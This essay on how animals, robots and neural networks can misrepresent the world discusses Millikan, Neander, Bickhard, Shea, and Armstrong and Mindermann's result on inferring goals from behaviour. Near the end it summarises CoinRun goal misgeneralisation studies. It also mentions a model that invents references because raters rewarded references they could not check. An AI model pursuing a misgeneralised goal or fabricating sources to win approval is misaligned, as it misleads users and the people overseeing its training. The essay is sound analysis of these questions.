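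This works less well for the blue-firing robot. Blue uniforms and holograms both trigger its laser, but neither link depends on the other. Both depend on the link between blue light at the sensor and the robot's blue reading. So the reading means "blue light at the sensor", and the robot makes no error with the hologram or the lens. One could raise the same worry about H, since horses and cows at night both cause it by looking like horses. Fodor could answer that the robot has only one way to detect anything, whereas people recognise horses in many ways, such as by sound and smell, that don't all depend on a single appearance.

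Fodor's theory also refers to an "intact" perceiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry suggests this means someone whose senses and thinking work properly, in which case Fodor needs an account of proper function after all.

### What the frog's fly-detector is for

On most function-based theories, the function of a part is, roughly, whatever earlier parts of the same kind did that led natural selection to preserve them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is their function.

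The philosopher Ruth Millikan applies this to the *consumer* of a state, meaning whatever uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped them in the past only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if many slaps were false alarms. Similarly, following the magnets helped the bacteria only when it took them away from oxygen, so on her approach that is what the magnets' direction stands for.

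Frogs flick their tongues at anything suitably small, dark and moving. This helped their ancestors only when they caught food, so Millikan holds that the state that triggers the tongue means "frog food". On her view, a frog that strikes at a moving dot on a screen has made a mistake.

Karen Neander looks instead at the visual system that produces the state. Selection favoured this system for responding to small, dark, moving things. It cannot have favoured the system for responding to nutritional value, which the system cannot detect. For Neander the state therefore means something like "small, dark, moving thing", and the frog is right about the dot. It can still be wrong in other cases. For example, a frog with damage to the thalamus, a brain region, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

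Neander also has an answer to Dretske's problem about near and distant causes. Selection favoured responding to a pattern of light on the retina only because this let frogs respond to the thing in front of them, and not the reverse. The state is therefore about the thing and not the light.

Critics of Millikan say her method makes meanings too specific. A fly that carries a disease does not help the frog, nor does a healthy fly with a crow standing beside it, so the frog's internal state might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to make a different objection. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that occurs when they see red things. They enjoy it, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise, and this keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that the state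 means "fewer snorf this way", because that is what helped the kimu survive. But if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will hurry towards it, and most people would say they are attracted to red and know nothing about snorf.

Neander's view fits the kimu better. It also fits mainstream theories of vision, in which a visual system represents visible features before invisible ones. But it implies that the frog makes no mistake in the case that led people to think of frogs as fallible. Neander also has to explain how any creature comes to represent food or danger.

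Fodor thought that appealing to evolution could not settle which of these answers is right. If nearly all the small, dark, moving things in the pond were flies, then snapping at such things was just as useful as snapping at flies. The usual reply is that selection favours a trait for the effects that help the animal survive, so hearts are for pumping and not for thumping, even though the two always go together. This reply works for hearts, but it doesn't settle what the frog's state means, because the fly's appearance triggered the strike and its nutrients fed the frog. The philosopher Nicholas Agar includes both properties, so on his view the state means "small, dark, moving food". Baker and colleagues report that researchers are still debating the question.

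### Shea's task functions

Traffic lights and computers are too recent for natural selection to have given people states that represent them. In 2018 the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed a broader notion, the *task function*. A system has the task of producing an outcome if it produces that outcome across a range of circumstances, and if its behaviour has been preserved because of that outcome, whether by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by helping to keep the organism alive. On his account, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains how the system accomplishes its task.

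For example, a bird pecks at various pellets, finds that the red ones taste good and learns to peck only those. Its ancestors may never have seen a red pellet, but the bird now has a state that represents red pellets, and it can mistake a red bead for one.

Shea gives a list of processes because a general rule would count too many effects as functions. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. According to Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Shea includes learning because complex systems in nature develop through learning as well as selection, and so come to produce outcomes robustly. That is a reasonable basis for a list, but it partly justifies functions by their usefulness in explanation, much as Dennett does with beliefs.

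### A program that someone wrote by hand

No process of selection or learning produced the program in Alexander's robot. *Rethinking Biological Functions* points out that newly invented tools are a known difficulty for theories that derive all functions from past selection, since a new gadget can obviously have a function. The robot's functions must come from its designer. If the designer included the blue reading to indicate blue uniforms, the reading is false when the hologram causes it and when a yellow object causes it through the lens.

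A robot running a hand-written program makes errors only relative to what its designer intended, so in one respect error again depends on an observer. Theories of function are meant to explain how anything has meaning without assuming that something already does. They cannot do this for a hand-written program, because the designer's intentions already have meaning.

The designer's intention differs from other observers' wishes because it is a fact about the past, which a saboteur cannot change by wanting yellow objects destroyed. Dennett would let the standard for error change with the machine's use, as it did for the drinks machine in Panama. Someone who ties the standard to the original design can say that the robot misperceives the yellow object even if all its current users are pleased with the result.

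Kripke's puzzle about what the designer meant also remains. Even without that puzzle, the designer may never have thought about holograms. Nothing would then settle whether a hologram counts as one of the "blue things" in the specification, so there would be no answer to whether the robot was mistaken about it.

### A robot trained by reward

In *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering*, the robot learns to fire because training rewards it for destroying blue objects. Butlin contrasts this kind of training, reinforcement learning, with supervised learning. His example of supervised learning is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. After each picture, training compared AlexNet's answer with the correct label and adjusted the network to make that label more likely. A reinforcement learner receives a numerical reward instead of correct answers, and its actions affect what it encounters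 next.

One method that Butlin explains, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

Suppose the robot can turn into a corridor, which earns nothing, or fire at something in a doorway, which earns 5. A blue object is at the end of the corridor, and destroying it earns 10. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update moves the estimate by the full amount. On the robot's first trip down the corridor, the estimate for firing at the blue object rises to 10. On its second trip, the update for turning into the corridor is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Turning into the corridor now has a higher estimate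 than firing at the doorway, although it has never earned anything directly.

Butlin argues that this is why reinforcement learners can have goals and AlexNet cannot. AlexNet's training preserved whatever produced correct labels, so parts of the network have functions. But its answer to one picture did not affect which picture came next, and it could not learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Butlin doesn't discuss representation, but if we combine his account with Shea's, AlexNet could misrepresent a picture without having a goal.

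On this account, a robot remains an agent after its engineers stop training it, because its training still explains what it does. Kenton and colleagues reach the opposite verdict on most such systems. If someone used supervised learning to build a network that copied the robot's every move, Butlin would say that the copy was not an agent, so he would give different verdicts on machines that behave identically.

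The same is true of perceptual error. Suppose the engineers leave the inverting lens on throughout training and reward the robot only for destroying objects that really are blue. It learns to fire when the camera registers yellow. When they take the lens off, it shoots yellow objects, and on Millikan's approach it mistakes them for blue ones. A second robot, trained without the lens to destroy yellow objects, could have the same circuits and fire at the same things without making a mistake.

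This example also helps to explain an objection in Mendelovici's *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (2012). Perhaps nothing is coloured the way it looks to us, in which case our experience of colour is always wrong in the same way. Mendelovici argues that theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for this. On such theories, if the lens was on throughout training, the robot's states took their meaning from what was really there at the time, so the lens could not mislead it. That seems right for the robot, but it is less clear that our own senses could not have been misleading us from the start.

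The function that comes from training can differ from the one the engineers wanted. The post about the trained robot describes a surgical machine meant to destroy cancer cells marked with blue dye. But some healthy cells are blue, some cancerous ones are not, and some of the dye floats free. If training rewards the robot for every blue cell, it has learned to find blue cells, and it makes no perceptual error when it destroys a healthy blue one, though the surgeons would still call this a disaster. The standard for the robot's perception now comes from training rather than from what anybody wanted, so an internalist has a better case here than with the hand-written program.

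### A model trained to predict text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large collection of text. Butlin compares this to supervised learning, because the text supplies the correct answer and the model's predictions do not affect what text comes next. On his view, a model with only this training has the function of predicting text but has no goals.

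*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (Wentworth and Petersen, 2025) discusses what this implies for falsehoods. ("Interp" is interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do.) Petersen says that if a model outputs "the earth is flat", we can call this a hallucination only by our standards, just as a false sentence in Wikipedia is false only through the people who read it. By the model's own standard, it may be predicting the next words well.

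Petersen is right about some cases. If the prompt is the opening of a flat-earth pamphlet, "the earth is flat" is a good prediction. After a more neutral opening, the model might give that sentence a probability of 1%, and if one writer in a hundred would have continued that way, that probability is correct. A program that picks words at random according to these probabilities will still occasionally print the false sentence.

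A model can also fail by its own standard, which is prediction. It does so if the prompt is the opening of an astronomy textbook and it makes "the earth is flat" the most likely continuation. Its internal states can also be false. Wentworth suggests that training might shape a pattern of activity to occur exactly when horses are involved. If that pattern occurs while the model reads a story about a cow called Dobbin, and the model predicts "neighed" where the story has "mooed", the pattern is false on that occasion. The standard comes from training, which preserved the pattern because it improved predictions about horses. It is harder to say whether the pattern is about horses or about passages that mention them, since the model has only received text.

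Most models that people use have had further training. Butlin's example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to give answers that human judges rated highly. This training adds a function, and whether a falsehood counts as a failure depends on what the judges rewarded. If they preferred answers with references but could not check them, a model that invents a reference may again be performing its function. A false answer is a failure if training rewards only answers that pass a check, as in much training on mathematics. So Petersen's claim applies most clearly to models that have only learned to predict text.

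Baker and colleagues also note that further training on a new task can repurpose a network's existing representations. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but they are no longer for flying, and some philosophers therefore tie functions to recent selection. By the same reasoning, a state that further training keeps reinforcing takes on a new function. The philosopher Peter Schwartz suggests that a trait keeps its old function during a period without selection as long as it remains useful. If the same holds for states that further training leaves alone, the horse pattern would still mean what it did before, provided it remained useful.

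### Is training enough like natural selection?

Butlin finds five elements in both selection and training: something with features that can change, an environment, inputs from the environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features last. He admits the analogy is imperfect, since selection works on populations and training on a single system. This difference is probably not serious, because human learning also changes a single brain, and if such learning produced no functions, these theories could not explain most of the concepts people have.

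One reader of the dialogue raised a harder problem about the cow. Suppose nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, so selection never acted against responding to one. The response to tonight's cow is a by-product of useful past responses, but so is the response to any horse seen for the first time. Why should only the response to the cow be a mistake? Millikan would answer that horses, not cows, explain why the response was useful. This seems right, but someone could say that horse-shaped things explain it instead, which leads back to the dispute about the frog.

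The same reader proposed that a response is a mistake if later learning is going to remove it. If a friend says "that was a cow, look at the horns" and the viewer stops responding to cows in that way, the earlier response was a mistake. But on this proposal, a machine that someone will switch off tonight cannot make a mistake today, because it has no more learning to come.

Other readers doubted that the parts of a network have functions, because training rewards the performance of the whole. One imagined a network whose parts respond to odd mixtures, such as "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula". With enough such parts in the right arrangement, the network could recognise everything perfectly even though no part had the function of indicating horses. Training calculates a separate correction for each connection, so it acts on parts more directly than natural selection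 does. But a connection is not a state that could be about horses, and researchers have to find out by experiment whether a given network contains any such state. Wentworth presents functions only as one way to tackle misrepresentation, and says they may not be the right one.

Finally, engineers' intentions do not determine the functions that training produces, even though engineers choose the feedback and nobody chose the conditions under which frogs evolved. A dog breeder may want brave dogs but keep the ones that bark most. The breeder's wishes explain why there was any selection, but the selection favoured barking. Engineers can likewise be wrong about what their training has rewarded.

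### Blue object or blue pixels?

The reward-trained robot gives the theories a fair test, because it has a history of feedback. Suppose it learned without the lens, with a single camera, and received a reward whenever it destroyed a blue object. There were no holograms during training. The theories interpret its blue reading as follows:

| Theory | Meaning of the blue reading | Hologram | Yellow object through the lens |
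|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | blue light at the sensor | true | true |
| Dretske (1986) | nothing definite, since the robot has only one way to detect blue things | no answer | no answer |
| Neander | something blue over there | arguably true | false |
| Millikan | a blue object over there that the laser can destroy | false | false |

Neander's answer on the hologram is uncertain. The circuit responds to colour and has never responded to solidity, but it is debatable whether a hologram counts as something blue.

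Neander and Millikan agree that the robot misperceives the yellow object, so on either theory, function rules out "blue pixels" as what the reading means. Function does not decide between the two theories, just as it did not for the frog. Better training could reduce the disagreement. If engineers gave the robot a depth sensor and included holograms that earned no reward, it would learn to respond to solid blue objects, and Neander and Millikan would then both say that the reading means something like "solid blue object".

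Some philosophers think the whole project has failed. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University who said nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post is more optimistic and credits Dretske, Millikan and Fodor with important progress.

### A standard the machine cannot consult

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya object to every theory that bases the standard for error on the past. A frog has no access to the lives of its ancestors, so its history of selection cannot affect what it does now. Only an outside observer can know that history, and the observer's own ability to represent things must then be explained in the same way, so they argue that the explanation never ends.

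The second part of this objection seems mistaken. An observer has to know a history to describe it, but the history exists whether or not anyone knows it. A forged banknote is a forgery because of where it came from, even if it is a perfect copy and nobody finds out. The first part is stronger, although Dretske could reply that history explains why the frog has its detector at all.

They give the example of a neural network that classifies a young face as "old" because someone has painted wrinkles on it. In their view, the network has made no mistake from its own perspective, because the wrinkles it detected were there. If training gave it the function of judging age, Millikan would say that it had misrepresented the face. But nothing in the network compares wrinkles with age, so it could not detect the error.

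## The view that error must be detectable by the machine itself

A neural network that mistakes painted wrinkles for old age cannot detect its error. The philosopher Mark Bickhard, in *Robots and Representations*, argues that a state is a representation for a system only if it can be true or false for that system. He calls his requirement "system detectable error", and it means that the system must be able to detect by its own means that the state is false. On his view, the network's answer may represent something for the people who use it, but not for the network itself.

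Bickhard's targets include Fodor, Dretske and Millikan, whose standards for error depend on facts that a frog cannot check. In *Interaction and Representation*, he also gives a counterexample to Fodor. A signalling molecule docks on a cell and sets off activity inside it. A poison that mimics the molecule sets off the same activity. The poison can do this only because the real molecule can, while the real molecule's effect does not depend on the poison's. Fodor thought this one-way dependence would make a state mean one thing and not another. But the poison only disrupts the cell, and nothing in the cell seems to represent anything.

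Bickhard's main reason for the requirement is that a system can learn from an error only if it detects the error. This explains why detectable errors are useful to a robot, but it doesn't show that undetectable ones are impossible. *Error detection is not necessary for representation*, a paper in *Mind & Language*, calls the requirement unmotivated.

### A robot and a glass wall

Suppose a wheeled robot needs to reach its charger, which is on the far side of a glass wall. The robot has a bumper switch, a map divided into squares, and a laser range sensor whose beam passes through the glass. On Bickhard's account, its error would go like this:

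1. The range sensor finds nothing ahead. So far this only sorts the robot's situation with others in which the sensor finds nothing.
2. The program sets two pointers, which are just addresses in its memory. One picks out the routine for rolling forward two metres. The other picks out the state the robot should be in when that routine ends, with the wheel counter at two metres and the bumper switch at 0.
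3. The program compares the available routines by their expected end states and selects this one.
4. The robot hits the glass after 1.2 metres. The bumper switch changes to 1 and the wheels stop, so the expected end state does not occur.
5. The program registers the failure, marks the square ahead as blocked and selects another route.

The expected end state has to be inside the robot. If it were "the robot is across the room", the theory would presuppose what it is meant to explain, which is how a robot can represent being across the room. The pointers therefore imply only that the robot is in a place where rolling forward two metres leaves the bumper at 0. That would be true in front of a bead curtain, but it is false in front of the glass.

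A robot could build a richer picture by linking many such expectations. Bickhard's example is a child with a toy block, who can look at it, throw it or chew it. Doing any one of these leaves the others possible, and all of them remain possible after the block has spent a night in the toy box, but not after it has been burned. He suggests that for an infant a block is just this set of possibilities.

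A failed expectation shows that at least one of the robot's assumptions was false, but not which one. The robot would also have stopped short if its battery had died. Marking the square as blocked is therefore a further guess, which could be wrong too.

### What the blue-firing robot would need

Alexander's robot has no pointer to an expected result. It fires and moves on, so neither the hologram nor the lens can violate an expectation. On Bickhard's view, the robot therefore represents nothing and makes no perceptual error.

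The robot that Wei Dai proposed comes closer to detecting its own errors, since it predicts that firing will change a cell's colour, and that prediction fails when it fires at the hologram. But it would not detect the colour-inverting lens. If the beam chars a yellow object, turning it black, the camera registers a change from blue to white through the lens, which fits the robot's prediction that the colour would change. To detect the lens, the robot would need a prediction that the lens causes to fail, such as that a blue patch on its own turret will look blue.

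### Why a failed expectation counts as a mistake

A mismatch between a pointer and the state that follows is an error only if the pointer has the function of picking out the right state. Millikan would base that function on the system's history, but a robot cannot consult its history. Bickhard instead starts with systems that need a constant exchange with their surroundings to continue existing, such as a flame, whose heat keeps the fuel hot enough to burn and draws in fresh air. On his account, a process serves a function for a system if it helps to keep the system going. The heart of a lion that popped into existence this morning would therefore serve a function, even though the lion has no ancestors.

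This suits animals better than robots, since most robots depend on people to charge and repair them. The robot at the glass wall may qualify because finding a way round the glass helps it reach its charger. A post-delivery robot running the same program would bump into the same glass, but it is harder to say why its failed expectation is a mistake for the robot and not just for the post room. Bickhard says that moderately complex robots in general have representations of their own, so he presumably wouldn't want to treat these two differently.

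### Mistakes as bad predictions

A reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposed a similar view of the cow at night. When the cow activates someone's "horse" neuron, this is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch would show. Someone who confidently predicts a horse and then sees a cow was wrong. But if someone predicts a 50% chance of brown fur and a 50% chance of black and white patches, perhaps the neuron means "horse or cow at night" and they made no mistake. The reader preferred this to an account based on function because people can be wrong about things that never mattered to their ancestors' survival, as when someone mistakes a comet for a star.

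This separates two meanings that the evidence from past triggers could not separate. What makes a prediction bad is less clear. Suppose that horses cause 95 out of every 100 activations and cows cause the rest, and that the viewer gives a 95% chance to seeing a horse. Those odds are right, but tonight the animal is a cow. The viewer has made no mistake if a bad prediction is one with the wrong odds. But if a prediction is bad whenever the less likely outcome occurs, then someone who correctly gives a die a five-in-six chance of not landing on six is mistaken every time it lands on six.

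The proposal also assumes that the prediction is about fur. If the prediction is itself a pattern of activity, something has to make it mean "brown fur" and not "brown fur or patches at night". Bickhard's internal end states are meant to avoid this problem, because the robot can enter or fail to enter such a state without representing it.

### Dilworth's gallery alarm

Dilworth (2006), in *A reflexive dispositional analysis of mechanistic perception*, also ties perception to action but does not require expectation. On his account, a machine perceives a thing if the thing causes the machine, through a sensor, to acquire a disposition towards that same thing. A security system that responds to an intruder in an art gallery by trapping him behind steel shutters perceives him, but a camera that only records him does not.

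The disposition also determines which of the many causes of a sensor's signal the machine perceives. If a microphone controls the shutters, the system perceives the intruder, but if the same microphone controls a noise-cancelling device, the system perceives only the sound. By this reasoning, the robot that shoots at blue objects perceives those objects and not the light at its camera.

Dilworth describes a security system that becomes so sensitive that a fly's buzzing closes the shutters. He says that it misperceives the fly as an intruder, and that the microphone may be working as before, because the change can lie entirely in how the system responds to the signal. But his definition doesn't explain why this is an error. By that definition the system perceives the fly, because the fly has caused the system to respond to it. Closing the shutters is wrong only because the gallery's owners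 wanted to trap people. The system can't tell that it has caught a fly, so on Bickhard's view it has made no error of its own.

Dilworth also claims that whether a machine misperceives something depends mainly on how the machine responds. The colour-inverting lens is a difficulty for this claim because it changes what reaches the camera but not how the robot responds to each camera reading.

### Do learning systems already detect their errors?

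Many learning systems compute a prediction error. Suppose the reward-trained robot has learned to expect a reward of 10 from firing at a blue object, and the engineers fit the lens while training continues. The robot fires at a yellow object and receives nothing. If it also expects no later reward, its prediction error is 0 − 10 = −10, so it lowers its estimate. After enough of these shots, it will stop firing at things that look blue.

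This seems to meet Bickhard's condition, since the robot acts, expects an internal result, registers that the result didn't occur and changes what it does. But its false expectation is that firing will bring a reward of 10. Whether the robot has also mistaken the object for a blue one depends on what else it expects of blue objects.

Engineers often turn off rewards and learning before they deploy a system. The robot would then fire at yellow objects for as long as the lens stayed on, and nothing in it would register a failure. On this view, the same estimate could be false for the robot during training and neither true nor false afterwards.

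Training an image classifier also involves computing an error, but only against labels people have supplied. Bickhard says such networks only sort their inputs into classes and do not take anything to be the source of those inputs. A language model learning to predict text is a less obvious case, because it makes predictions but does not interact with anything. A model that writes a program, runs it, receives an error message and rewrites the program comes much closer to what Bickhard requires.

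### A distorted map that works

In *Perceptual Distortions and Autonomous Representation Learning in a Minimal Robotic System*, Warutumo and wa Maina (2025) simulated a two-wheeled robot in an arena ten metres square. It had a compass and sixteen distance sensors, whose readings were not proportional to distance. The robot moved at random, changing its wheel speeds every five seconds. When the researchers plotted its positions by their sensor readings, parallel lines became curves, and a regular grid was stretched in some places and squeezed in others. But readings taken while the robot faced roughly the same way fell into four groups, which matched the four walls.

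The warping that Warutumo and wa Maina call a perceptual distortion need not involve any error. Suppose a sensor's reading is the square of the distance in metres, so that it reads 16 at four metres, 9 at three and 4 at two. A robot could learn that rolling a metre towards the wall changes a 16 to a 9 and a 9 to a 4, and it would always be right. An onlooker who took the 16 to mean sixteen metres would place the wall outside the arena, but that would be the onlooker's mistake. Noise is more harmful because, in the simulation, it made distant places give similar readings, and a robot that expected the same result in two such places would sometimes be wrong.

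On Bickhard's view, a distortion that could never cause an expectation to fail is not an error. Anyone who thinks, as Mendelovici does, that our experience of colour might be wrong in the same way all the time will find this view too lenient.

Warutumo and wa Maina also say that the robot navigated successfully in its distorted space, but their experiment doesn't show this. The robot never used its readings to steer, and the researchers themselves found the four groups by analysing the recorded data. Since the robot expected nothing, it had no representation of the arena by Bickhard's standard.

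### Errors that nobody finds out about

People often misperceive things without learning that they did. *Beyond Illusions* reports that we make fundamental mistakes about how slippery surfaces are, but never experience these mistakes as illusions. We seem to accept the first perception that doesn't interfere with what we are doing. Someone who mistakes an icy step for a dry one has still misperceived it, even if they then use the other staircase and never find out.

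Bickhard can allow this, because he requires only that an error be "at least potentially detectable". If the robot had turned away before reaching the glass, its expectation would still have been false, since rolling forward would have set off the bumper.

The reply depends on what "potentially" covers. If it covers what a system could detect with extra parts, the blue-firing robot qualifies, because someone could paint a patch on its turret and add a few lines of code. The condition would then exclude almost nothing. "Potentially" should therefore cover only what the system, as it is, would register if it acted on the expectation.

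It is uncertain whether frogs qualify on that reading. *Representation and Rationality* notes that frogs may be unable to detect failure, at least with the things they snap at, whereas Macbeth can reach for the dagger he sees and find nothing there. Bickhard holds that the frog's state represents a chance to flick its tongue and eat, not a fly. A frog that strikes at a dot on a screen gets nothing to eat, so its expectation fails. But a frog that swallows a lead pellet may get everything it expected, unless the expected result includes being nourished.

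Visual illusions raise another difficulty. *Error detection is not necessary for representation* argues that the condition rules out representations that researchers have proposed to explain illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them. The viewer has then detected the error, but the part of the visual system that produces the appearance apparently has not. Bickhard could reply that the error belongs to the whole person, but he would then have to deny that the part has a false representation of its own, which an explanation of the illusion may need.

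### When the detector is wrong

Suppose the robot's bumper switch has stuck at 0. The robot reaches the glass and its wheels spin until the counter shows two metres, so the expected end state occurs. Bickhard says that what makes such an expectation right or wrong is whether the system enters the expected state, so this one was right, even though the robot is still pressed against the glass. He could answer that the robot's next expectation will fail, perhaps that it will make contact with the charger. But that failure would not make the expectation about rolling forward false.

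*Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* avoids this result by combining error detection with a function-based theory of what makes a state false. On this account, a system detects errors by checking whether its states are consistent. The robot's wheel counter shows it has moved two metres, but its camera view has not changed, so something is wrong. If the robot fails to make this comparison, its state is still false, because the comparison is only a way of detecting the error.

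People seem to have more than one way of detecting their own errors. *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants could not see the target on some trials. Most participants could still report detectable errors on those trials, although an early brain signal associated with errors was missing. Dumsky concludes that people have two independent systems for monitoring errors. Having a second system makes it less likely that an error will go unnoticed, but both can still fail.

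### A thermostat with a timer

Bickhard includes simple feedback devices among the systems that error can guide, but a thermostat's error signal measures the difference between the sensed temperature and the set temperature, not whether an expectation has failed. If the heater breaks, an ordinary thermostat keeps signalling for heat and cannot detect that the heating has not worked.

Suppose someone adds a timer that sounds an alarm if the sensor is no warmer after half an hour of heating. The thermostat then has an action, an expected result and a way to register failure, and it is odd that a simple timer would be enough to give it representations of its own. Bickhard could reply that his pointers are for choosing between several actions and a thermostat has only one, but a unit that can heat, cool or ventilate would still qualify.

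Even the thermostat with a timer would not detect the candle beside its sensor. When it calls for heat, the sensor gets warmer as expected, but the room stays five degrees too cold.

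## Can behaviour tell a mistaken perception from a different goal?

The candle fooled the thermostat only if the thermostat's goal was to keep the room warm. This is an example of Chisholm's circle, in which we need to know what someone wants to infer their beliefs from their behaviour, and need to know their beliefs to infer what they want. Chisholm and the philosopher Peter Geach both made this point in 1957.

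*A Black Swan Hypothesis* gives an insurance example in which most people would pay a premium of 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the average loss without insurance is only 10. The paper attributes this to people misperceiving both the size of the loss and its probability. Anyone who thought the probability was above 1.5% would expect to save money by paying. But someone who knows it is exactly 1% might also pay, because they prefer a small certain loss to a gamble.

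Some misperceptions do not change behaviour. The same paper proves that if someone makes a single choice and exaggerates the rewards without changing their ranking, they choose exactly as they would with accurate perception.

### Four readings of the same shots

Suppose an observer has watched the blue-firing robot only with the colour-inverting lens on. It has fired at every yellow object and passed every blue one. At least four descriptions fit:

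| What the robot wants | What it takes the yellow objects for | Has it misperceived them? | What it should do without the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue things gone | Blue things | Yes | Fire at blue things |
| Yellow things gone | Yellow things | No | Fire at yellow things |
| To fire at whatever its camera registers as blue | Nothing beyond a blue reading | No | Fire at blue things |
| Nothing | Nothing | No | No prediction |

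Taking the lens off doesn't settle whether the robot's goal is to destroy blue things or yellow things. The robot then fires at blue things, but its goal could still be to destroy yellow ones if the lens had been correcting its eyesight and it now mistakes blue for yellow. This would even be the natural description if engineers had trained the robot with the lens on and rewarded it for destroying yellow things. A robot with either goal would fire at the same objects with and without the lens, and the two descriptions differ only in which of those shots are mistakes.

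### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the problem a mathematical form. They were interested in machines that try to work out what people want by watching them. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because it works back from behaviour to a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the agent under observation with three things:

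- A policy π gives the agent's action in every situation.
- A reward function R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. It represents what the agent wants.
- A planner p turns a reward function into a policy. It contains everything else about how the agent decides, including its biases and false beliefs.

A planner p and a reward function R fit the agent's behaviour π if p(R) = π. The observer sees π and has to work out p and R.

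With the lens on, the robot's policy is to fire at yellow objects and pass on blue ones. Suppose its goal is to remove blue objects. Firing at a blue object is worth 1, firing at a yellow one is worth −1 because it wastes energy, and passing is worth 0. A planner with a perceptual error that swaps the two colours before it picks the best action would produce exactly this policy.

But for any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed policy. The proof is one line long, because a planner can simply ignore the reward and output π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no goals. Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy:

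1. **(p_π, 0)** The reward is zero for everything, and the planner p_π outputs π whatever the reward. This is the robot that wants nothing.
2. **(p_g, R_π)** The reward R_π is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for doing anything else. The "greedy" planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This robot wants to do precisely what it does, much like the one that wants to fire at whatever registers as blue.
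3. **(−p_g, −R_π)** The reward is −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for doing anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. This robot hates everything it does and always does the worst thing available.

One can reverse any other pair in the same way. The robot might want blue things protected and yellow things destroyed, but mistake each colour for the other and always choose the action it thinks is worst. These two faults would cancel out, so it would always get what it wanted.

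### Why the simplest explanation may not help

Scientists' usual preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out these absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. A few extra instructions then turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. So if the simplest pair that fits takes K bits, each degenerate pair takes at most K + c, where c is the length of the instructions for these two steps. A preference for simplicity also can't separate a goal from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward function only adds two minus signs.

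They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than these. For instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate description of human planning would have to include many details like this.

A preference for simple explanations could therefore bias an observer against finding errors. An agent with no goal, or whose goal is to do exactly what it does, never falls short of its own goal. The simpler explanation of the thermostat beside the candle also left no error to find.

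The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation and how the environment works, so further watching cannot help. It also assumes that the observer knows nothing about the planner, and that explanations are written in a "reasonable" programming language, in which instructions like "pick the largest" are short. The result would be false in a language designed so that the sensible explanation is a single character.

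The constant c is tiny compared with the complexity of a person's behaviour. But the blue-firing robot's program is only a few lines long, so c might be as large as the difference in complexity between the explanations we want to compare. Simplicity could therefore be a fair guide for a robot like this even if it fails for people or large neural networks.

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. In an experiment described in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants saw an agent's movements without knowing its preferences, and they could not assume that its beliefs were accurate. Their written explanations mostly appealed to false beliefs or to preferences, and the same kinds of explanation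 scored highly in a computer model. It is less clear that assumptions that work for people also work for machines, which can combine goals and senses in ways that people never do.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A well-known experiment on machines that seem to pursue the wrong goal raises the same question. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dealt with the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

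They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in the level.

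Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right collected a moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it.

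The agent may never have had the coin as its goal, or it may have been aiming for the coin and made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues conclude that it had learned to "move right", but they write in their introduction that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position, which would be a perceptual error. The agent could also have been aiming for the coin and taken it to be at the far right, whatever the screen showed.

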